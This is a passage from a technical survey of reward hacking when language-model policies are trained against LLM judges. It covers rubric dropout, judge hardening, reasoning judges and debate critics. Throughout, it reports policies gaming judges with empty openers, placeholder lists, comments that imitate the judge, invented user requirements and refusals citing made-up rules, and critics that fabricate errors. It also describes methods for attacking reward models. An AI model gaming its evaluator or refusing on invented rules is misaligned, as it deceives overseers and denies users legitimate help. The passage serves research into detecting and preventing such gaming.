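Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts whose rubrics averaged almost 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score on two benchmarks with different prompts and rubrics. The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, when policies trained without dropout were already gaming the judge.

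| Policy | Dropout | HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | ResearchQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | none | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| | about 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| | about 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | none | 23.2% | 41.6% |
| | about 30% | 23.9% | 47.0% |
| | about 50% | 26.2% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | none | 16.3% | 34.4% |
| | about 30% | 18.0% | 36.8% |
| | about 50% | 16.3% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Between its peak and step 600, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on ResearchQA fell by 21.5 percentage points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Early stopping would have helped more, because the peak without dropout was ten points above the late average with 50% dropout. Dropout raised the peak by only about two points, so it is mainly useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

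The improvement came from criteria that require substance. On ResearchQA at step 600, the training judge accepted 88% to 90% of criteria with or without dropout, while the gold judge accepted 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with half the criteria dropped. For criteria that require a comparison, the gold judge's acceptance rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. Late in training without dropout, the policy's science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

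Almost every setting had only one training run, so it is hard to know how much of any difference is due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout, and its gold score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The medical improvements in the table are no larger than this difference between identical runs. The 7-point improvement on ResearchQA is better evidence, and dropout still did better on both benchmarks in extended runs of the 8-billion-parameter policy over two full passes through the data.

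Too much dropout lowers the gold score. In medical runs with the largest policy, dropout fractions from 20% to 50% gave gold scores between 28.5% and 30.1%, all above the 28.2% without dropout. At 60%, the score was 27.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

They also tried the opposite approach, using a simplified version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. In a single run, its gold score was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. This may be because the answers differ most on the criteria that the policy is starting to game, so the extra weight speeds up the gaming.

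### Near-duplicates and linked criteria

Dropping each criterion independently at random works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. One medical rubric had several criteria about the age at which children get a particular elbow injury. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. In a sample of science answers, dropping about half the criteria removed only 20% of the variation in reward.

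Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so a requirement disappears 50% of the time however often the rubric repeats it. Yang and colleagues form the groups once, before training, with a model that measures text similarity. Block dropout raised the gold score by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 in medicine compared with independent dropout. The 2.8-point figure again depends on which runs they compare, because the other pair of runs for the same policy favoured independent dropout by 1.1 points.

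Unanimity can also be applied inside a rubric, without any randomness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines medical training in which a policy could make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easy ones. A 4-billion-parameter policy's score on the benchmark's prompt-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to check whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

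The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without changing their wording, and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss. When they also gave each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8, still well below the untrained policy's.

Before training, naming a specific item in an answer without analysing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Random dropout would leave much of the incentive to add such items in place, because an added item would still earn points whenever its criterion was not dropped.

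### Rotating the whole prompt

Rewording the judge's entire prompt is easy. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe AgentTune, a library that picks a judge prompt at random for each call so that a policy cannot adapt to one fixed prompt. They intend the judge mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every answer during training would be slow. They report no test of the random selection.

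No controlled test of randomising the judge's prompt appears to have been published. Such a test would compare gold scores over time for two policies trained identically, except that one has a fixed judge prompt and the other has paraphrased or rotated prompts. There also appear to be no published controlled tests of shuffling the order of criteria or switching between judge models during training. The results for rubric dropout can't substitute for these tests, because dropout changes which requirements count, while paraphrasing changes only their wording.

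AgentTune's separate draw for each call also has the drawback described above, because some prompts may be more lenient than others. The library has another mode that avoids this problem by having the judge rank all the answers in a single prompt.

The share of groups that the better judge marks limits how much protection switching between judge models can give. If a strong judge is too expensive to use throughout and marks one group in ten, an exploit that fools only the cheaper judge would keep 90% of its average advantage on a hard prompt where nothing else earns a reward.

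### Rewriting the rubric during training

Dropout can only hide existing criteria, so it can't add a requirement that the rubric's author forgot. In a deliberately simple example from *DR Tulu* (2025), the policy had to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that lets models look up documents. The initial rubric only required the answer to mention the first paper to propose the technique, which takes one sentence.

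Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while training is in progress.

1. The current policy and an earlier version each answer the prompt.
2. A language model compares pairs of their answers and lists differences that the rubric does not cover.
3. It turns these into new criteria with weights and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
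4. The judge scores the answers on the original and the new criteria together, and the policy is updated.

The comparison can expose tricks such as self-praise, in which an answer includes a claim that its advice is the most relevant. One of the added criteria for the judge was to reward answers that avoid excessive detail and long lists.

Rezaei and colleagues compared training a 7-billion-parameter policy with fixed human-written rubrics and with the expanded ones. With the expanded rubrics, its win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0% on AlpacaEval and from 52.4% to 56.5% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of general instructions. After AlpacaEval's correction for answer length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the difference. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of changing the rubric from that of having more criteria.

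Another group could not reproduce the advantage. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy. The rubric writer receives a higher reward when its criteria separate the policy's answers, cover different aspects, resemble a reference rubric and help the policy improve its answers. Each answer's reward is its average score on several freshly written rubrics. The table gives the share of available points on HealthBench-Hard.

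| Training | 4-billion policy | 8-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 38.3% |
| Method of Rezaei and colleagues | 8.0% | 37.7% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 42.3% |

When Ding and colleagues stopped training the rubric writer but let it keep producing new rubrics, the policy's result fell between those from fixed rubrics and the full method. This suggests that both variety and adaptation helped. But each result comes from one run, and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers in training and in the test. If the policy had learned to exploit this judge, its test score would have been inflated too.

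Without reference rubrics, the 4-billion-parameter policy still reached 34.0% on HealthBench-Hard, but its score on a second medical benchmark fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%. Ding and colleagues warn that a policy and a rubric writer built on the same model may reinforce each other's biases.

It also matters which criteria change. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace a criterion only when every answer in the group gets full marks on it. Such a criterion doesn't affect the advantages, so replacing it loses no useful signal. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write video scripts, with four runs per method. The average score was 72.0 with fixed rubrics, 74.0 when the new criteria rewarded good qualities, and 75.8 when they penalised flaws in the current answers. Two earlier methods that change rubrics more freely scored 1.2 and 1.6 points below the corresponding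 fixed rubrics.

GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, which may have favoured the method, although blind human comparisons also supported it. The study measured script quality, not gaming. The replacement rule could help against an exploit that has spread to every answer in a group if the model writing the new criteria recognises the exploit as a flaw.

Rubrics can also deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting them. In *EvoLM*, more than 85% of the generated rubrics had a valid format at the start of training. Without a reward for valid formatting, that share fell to 23% by step 1,000. With the reward, it was 99%. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports rubrics that beat EvoLM's by 2.3 and 4.3 points on two benchmarks of judging accuracy. Both benchmarks test whether a judge prefers the better of two existing answers, so they don't measure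 whether a policy can learn to fool it.

A more basic limit, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, is that rubrics revised during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown, so an exploit earns some reward before anyone writes a criterion against it. Revision can also make matters worse if the new wording drifts towards what the policy already does. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) guards against this by accepting a revision only if it keeps the original requirement and brings the judge closer to reference verdicts on separate cases. For example, it would replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location".

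### Exploits that work under every wording

Random draws help only if some versions of the judge reject the exploit. If every version accepts it, the exploit gets the full advantage of 2.47 in the group of eight under averaging, random draws or unanimity.

Some flaws lie in the judge model itself, not in a particular criterion. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a chosen criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had accepted before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. GPT-4o-mini was also the training judge in the dropout experiments. If it accepts general statements for most criteria, an answer made of them will score well whichever criteria remain after dropout, which may help explain why the gold score kept falling.

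*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an even simpler exploit. A policy's answers collapsed into short openers such as "Thought process:" with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them even though it could compare each answer with a reference solution. The openers did not target any criterion that a randomised rubric could drop. The invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found also survived changes to the judge's instructions.

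Randomisation may steer a policy towards such exploits. Exposure, the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards a pattern, predicted which exploit a policy would find first. Suppose training uses 256 answers per step. One trick appears in 1% of answers but works on only one of four judge prompts, while another appears in 0.8% and works on all four. If the judge uses only the vulnerable prompt, the exposures are 2.56 and 2.05, so the policy will probably find the narrow trick first. Rotating the four prompts cuts the narrow trick's exposure to 0.64 and leaves the general trick's at 2.05.

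Developers can check for this before training by testing known exploits against every version of the prompt. Lyu and colleagues measured false-positive rates with the same prompt and settings they later used in training. For a rotated prompt, the relevant rate is the average over all versions. If the rate is high for every wording, developers need a different judge. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters accepted "Thought process:" on only 1.5% of 471 problems.

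## Building judges that are harder to fool

If a judge accepts an exploit under every wording of its prompt, developers can try to improve the judge itself. They can train it on answers that have fooled it, edit its weights or retrain it as the policy changes. They can also replace it with a larger model or one that reasons before it scores.

### Searching for a reward model's exploits

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method of searching for exploits in a judge before training a policy against it. The method uses two reward models, the target and a second one that may differ only in the order of its training data. One round has four steps.

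1. Reinforcement learning trains an attack policy to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores low.
2. A filter keeps only the attack answers on which the two models disagree strongly.
3. Each remaining attack answer forms a preference pair with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target scores above average. The ordinary answer counts as the better one.
4. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

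The next round attacks the new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Let s₁ be the target's score and s₂ the second model's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attack policy's reward is

s₁ − λ · s₂, if s₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt

Answers with a below-average score from the target model (s₁) always earn less. The researchers tried weights (λ) from 8 to 12 on the second model's score (s₂), so a low score from the second model counts far more than a high score from the target. With equal weights, the policy can end up producing answers that both models score well, though to different degrees, and the attack succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 93% for the full method. The filter keeps an answer if s₁ is above average and s₁ − λ · s₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean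 for ordinary answers.

In the simple example, suppose judge A is the target and judge B, which scores the exploit 0.2, is the second model. After rescaling, A scores the exploit 4.4 and B scores it −2.9. With λ = 10, the attack policy's reward is about 33 for the exploit and −9 for a good answer, and the exploit easily passes the filter. But if B also scored the exploit 1.0, the reward for it would be −40, and the attack policy would learn to avoid it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate.

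Nobody checks the quality of the attack answers before they enter the training data, so the method relies on disagreement as a sign of low quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among attack answers, where disagreement was much larger, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The researchers conclude that disagreement is useful for finding exploits but less suitable as a penalty during policy training.

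They also attacked three leading reward models, and people judged 50 pairs for each. The attack succeeded on 100% of pairs for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. One model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with meaningless text in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Exploits for one model rarely worked on another.

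### Policies trained on hardened reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against the hardened reward models. When a larger reward model supplied both the labels and the gold score, hardening raised the peak gold score only a little but largely prevented the later decline. With human preference data, policies trained against a hardened reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one.

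Hardening barely changed the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgements (84.0%, against 83.3% without hardening). Adding far more than 1,000 attack pairs made the resulting policies worse. The researchers suspect the pairs were too similar to one another.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, create difficult examples without training an attack policy. They alter existing answers and penalise the reward model when the altered version scores higher than the original:

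penalty = max( 0, score of altered answer − score of original answer )²

Their combined method applies this penalty to three kinds of alteration: simple changes to characters and words, word swaps chosen to raise the score, and inserted sentences unrelated to the prompt. It also trains the reward model to give correct preferences when small disturbances alter its internal representation of the words.

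The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. In the first three columns, an attack had up to 512 steps to edit a bad answer until it outscored a good one. The last column gives the share of inserted sentences that raised a good answer's score.

| Training | Simple edits | Score-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
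| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| On score-guided swaps only | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| On inserted sentences only | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on score-guided swaps gave little protection against inserted sentences. No training method in the table did much to stop plausible word swaps, which another language model proposes to fit the context. However, the combined method raised the average number of steps these swaps needed from 49 to 83.

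Tamber and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model and against one hardened with the combined method, each at two KL penalty strengths (β). The policy trained against the hardened model won 46.3% of comparisons with the other policy and lost 42.6% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The policy trained against the hardened model also tended to stay closer to the reference model.

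These differences are small but statistically significant. Stronger hardening produced equally good policies, even though it made the reward model worse at predicting ordinary preferences. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model also improved clearly on the starting model, so the comparison doesn't show whether hardening would prevent a collapse.

### Adding answers without content

Developers who know a type of exploit can add examples of it to the judge's training data. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tests this on judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. The researchers started with 160,000 answers marked right or wrong. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that as wrong. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, which they called Master-RMs, on all 180,000 examples.

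The judges were tested on five benchmarks with ten answers that each contained only a blank space, a punctuation mark or a short opener, and no solution. None of the ten was among the added examples.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the original data | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 2.9% |
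| Master-RM, 32 billion parameters | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the added examples removed most of the remaining vulnerability. However, Lyu and colleagues found a judge that ordinary fine-tuning had made more accurate but easier to exploit.

The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM agreed with human verdicts almost exactly as often as the judge without the added examples, so it had not simply become stricter about everything.

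The improvement extended to unseen patterns, including punctuation marks and openers in other languages, although the added examples were full sentences. But every test answer was empty, so the false-positive rates do not show whether the judges also became better at rejecting complete solutions that contain a mistake. The rates also come from a fixed set of answers, not from a policy searching for new ones.

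One defence that needs no training is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt, so that the judge sees only the answer and the reference solution. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the average false-positive rate on grade-school maths from 87.6% to 0.0%. On a general reasoning benchmark, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question for such tasks.

### Editing a reward model without retraining

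*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last step of a reward model. This step computes the score as h · F, where F is a list of numbers representing the answer and h is a list of weights. The method finds a direction in F that makes the model prefer flawed answers, then changes h so that this direction no longer raises the score.

1. Collect pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one, and keep those in which the reward model prefers the flawed answer.
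2. Subtract the sound answer's F from the flawed answer's F, average the differences over all the pairs and scale the result to length 1. Call it v.
3. Replace the weights with

h_new = h − α · (h · v) · v

If there are several kinds of flaw, the method removes the part of h that lies along any combination of their directions.

Suppose F has two numbers, one for correct content and one for confident tone, and h gives each a weight of 1. If a good answer has F = (0.6, 0) and an exploit has F = (0, 1), their scores are 0.6 and 1.0. After an edit with α = 1, both score 0.71. With α = 1.5, the good answer scores 0.76 and the exploit 0.56. In general, the edit multiplies the flawed answers' average lead by 1 − α, so α must be above 1 to put the sound answers ahead. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5.

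The tests used eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters and 1,203 pairs of sound and flawed answers, covering 13 kinds of flaw. Many pairs came from law and compliance, where lawyers helped write the sound answers and GPT-5-mini introduced the flaws. For each model, the edit targeted three or four kinds of flaw that the model handled badly. On new examples of these flaws, the models preferred the sound answer an average of 62% of the time before the edit and 86% after it. Fine-tuning on similar examples raised the average only to 70%.

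On flaws that the edit did not target, five models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, seven of the eight improved overall, but one model's accuracy on maths fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

The method needs access to the model's weights and a score computed in this way, so it does not work for prompted judges. The researchers measured how well the reward models judge existing flawed answers, but did not train a policy against an edited one. Such training could lead a policy to exploit a direction that the edit left in place.

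### Retraining on the policy's current answers

As a policy changes, its answers become less like the ones its reward model learned from. A common remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model on these labels and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

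This method uses the exploits that the policy has learned as examples for training the next reward model. In the simple example, 2,000 answers from the original policy would include only about 20 exploits, while 2,000 answers after training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would include about 980.

Gaming generally decreased from round to round, and gold scores rose. Most versions of the method brought only small gains after three rounds. Some gaming remained with every version after four rounds.

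Training each new reward model on data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. One likely reason is that a policy's latest answers contain few examples of exploits it no longer uses, so a reward model trained only on those answers may start rewarding the old exploits again.

The researchers also compared starting points for the policy. Restarting from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried over some or all of their earlier training often failed to recover if they had gamed the judge in an early round.

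Retraining can correct only the mistakes that the source of the new labels can detect. In this experiment, the labels came from the gold model itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that use a language model to label new answers, or that train the judge and the policy against each other without new human labels at every step. It warns that the judge and policy may settle on gaming that is harder to detect. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebRL, a web-browsing system that trains its reward model on the policy's own actions, but still lists robustness under continued training as an open problem.

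### Larger judges

Making the judge larger usually delays gaming without preventing it. Liu and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty did not stop gaming in experiments with small language-model judges, also varied the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained three policies against judges that score without reasoning first. By the end, every policy was gaming its judge severely, whatever the judge's size.

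Wang found that larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers. The table gives the share of a small policy's wrong maths solutions that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Parameters | Before training | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
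| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

The best judge still accepted almost half of the wrong solutions, and judges of similar size from different families gave very different results. Size does not reliably help against empty answers either. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Qwen2.5 judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters were quite accurate and had fairly low false-positive rates, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted more empty answers.

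### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Each judge first learned to imitate the reasoning and scores of the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Reinforcement learning then gave it a higher reward the closer its score was to the gold judge's.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
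| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.88 | rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.86 | rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, imitating long reasoning | 0.89 | kept rising |

The judge with rubrics and the judge that imitated long reasoning agreed with the gold judge almost equally often on existing answers, yet training against them gave opposite results. Agreement on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training.

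The length of the reasoning also mattered. The successful judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before giving its score. A judge that imitated reasoning of about 43 tokens led to severe gaming. One that used about 200 tokens produced better policies, though they were still worse on average than those from the long-reasoning judge. The judge's size mattered too, as the gold score eventually fell with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

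Training with one of the long-reasoning judges produced the policy that refused requests by citing invented rules, even though these judges would look like a solution by gold score alone. The gold scores of policies trained with them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had learned a behaviour the gold judge overrated.

The researchers saw the same problem with a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one. The policy learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then satisfy them. GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. On the benchmark's difficult prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 86.2%, almost the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 86.8%.

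Asking an existing judge to reason, without training it to do so, has mixed effects. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, adding reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The order of the judge's output may also matter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares judges that write a critique before their verdict, after it or not at all. Policies trained with judges that gave the verdict first and then the critique had the best average score in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was largest with the weaker judge. This may be because a weak judge that writes its critique first can base its verdict on a mistaken critique.

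### When the gold judge makes the same mistake

A stronger judge is useful as a gold measure only if it rejects the exploits that the training judge accepts. If both judges in the simple example scored the exploit 1.0, a policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would average 0.784 from either judge, but its average true value would be 0.294. Both judges' scores would rise together, as they would if the answers were improving.

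The more closely a training judge is taught to imitate the gold judge, the more of the gold judge's mistakes it will share, and the more a policy that exploits one will also exploit the other. We therefore can't tell from a rising gold score alone whether the training judge has become better or has learned the gold judge's weaknesses.

The exploits also fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, although GPT-4.1 was not used in training and the benchmark uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs. But the policies that started from two Qwen models did not reach the same level there.

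The same doubt applies to other evidence for hardened judges. Tamber and colleagues compared their policies using only Gemini 3 Flash, a language model. Bukharin and colleagues had both people and language models assess their attacks. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks as successful, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attack answers may have fooled the language models too.

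### Whether hardening only moves the problem

None of these experiments shows that a judge has no exploits left. Adv-RM stopped finding successful attacks after two rounds, but this result covers only the attacks its own search can find. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, blocking one exploit soon led the policy to another.

Hardening a judge can still help when the policy moves to another exploit, if the new exploit is rarer. Suppose the judge in the simple example learns to score the first exploit 0, but also scores a second kind of worthless answer 1.0. This second exploit makes up 0.1% of the original policy's answers, and the share of weak answers is reduced by the same amount.

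| Judge | True value, best-of-16 | True value, KL penalty of β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before hardening, exploit at 1% | 0.511 | 0.294 |
| After hardening, new exploit at 0.1% | 0.590 | 0.526 |

With 256 answers per training step, the judge would at first reward the new exploit about once every four steps, compared with 2.56 times per step for the old one, so the policy would probably take longer to find the new exploit. But without a KL penalty or early stopping, training could still end with the new exploit in almost every answer.

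The benefit is smaller when the remaining exploits are common. Ordinary wrong solutions are an example, because a weak policy writes many of them. They share no obvious feature that a judge could learn to reject, so the judge has to find the mistake in each one.

Hardening a judge can also overfit it to the examples developers use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the labels.

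Developers can check for this by leaving some kinds of exploit out of the hardening data and testing the judge on them afterwards. They can then train a new policy against the hardened judge and have people read the policy's highest-scoring answers, which may contain exploits that no existing test covers.

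## Adding a critic that argues against the answer

A critic is a second player that reads each answer and argues against it. Training rewards the critic when the judge rejects the answer, so the judge sees objections aimed at the current policy's mistakes. The critic looks for new exploits during training, whereas a hardened judge has learned from exploits that developers found before or between training runs. Researchers call the method debate training when a judge decides who wins.

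### What an objection has to achieve

In the simple example, judge A gives the exploit a score of 1.0. The table shows what a critic could change, assuming training reaches the optimum under a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

| Effect of the critic on the judge | Good | Weak | Exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.294 |
| Raises some doubt about the exploit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.550 |
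| Exposes the exploit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.576 |
| Lowers every score by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.294 |
| Persuades the judge to reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |

A critic helps only if its objections lower the scores of answers that game the judge more than they lower the scores of good answers. If the critic convinces the judge to reject every answer, the policy has no signal to learn from.

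### Debate training on maths problems

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

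1. The policy acts as the solver. It reasons privately, then writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all the visible text and decides whether the solver's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward r is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
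5. Training updates the shared policy on both roles, with about half of each batch for each.

Because the two rewards always add up to 1, neither role can gain by helping the other. Averaging eight verdicts makes the reward less noisy but requires more calls to the judge.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
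| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

The critic also made early stopping less important. Accuracy soon declined with the judge alone but stayed near its peak with a critic. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also remained stable for much longer with the critic.

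Slower training may explain some of this delay. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had less opportunity to find exploits in the same number of steps. However, slower training would not obviously explain the higher peak, and the policies also behaved differently.

When trained against the judge alone, the solver learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders remain possible after lunch. The solver answered 128 instead of the correct 704, and added that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic clean. The judge accepted the answer.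 During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Such tricks work on almost any problem. When the researchers trained the model on a fifth of the data, it began gaming the judge sooner. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less between problems than the mathematics does, so learning to fool the judge generalises more easily than learning to solve problems.

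In the debate runs, the solver did not show these behaviours late in training, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out skipped steps. In one case, the solver found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a boundary value was possible. The critic pointed out that an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root at that value. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the solution.

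### A weaker judge and a third turn

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The judge could now hardly solve the problems itself, so it depended more on what the two players wrote. The researchers compared the judge alone, the judge with a critique, and the judge with a critique that the solver could reply to.

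The judge's correlation with the truth held up best with the reply and worst without a critic, and the policies' accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, their accuracy came close to that of policies trained against the stronger judge with only a critique. The critique alone kept the stronger judge's verdicts stable, and adding the reply brought no further benefit.

The players' arguments were less encouraging than the scores. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it wrote in capital letters and accused the critic in turn. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics with the reply than without it.

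### When the critic games the judge

A critic also optimises against the judge and can exploit the judge's bias toward long or forceful text. Kenton and colleagues report that in early experiments critiques grew much longer, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and applied a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. Training was then stable at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

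The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error in full, and a weaker judge may need the full explanation. Kenton and colleagues regard gaming by the critic as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

Asking the critic to be honest did not help. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding brought it no reward. The critic behaved the same way whether its prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest case against the solution.

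This may be tolerable, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the client's case whether or not it is true. In one test with the weakened judge, they told both the solver and the critic to mislead it. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, but the solver learned to ignore the instruction to mislead and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

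Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on maths problems and also found that accuracy rose while the critic increasingly gamed the judge. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a version with four turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge came to reject many correct solutions.

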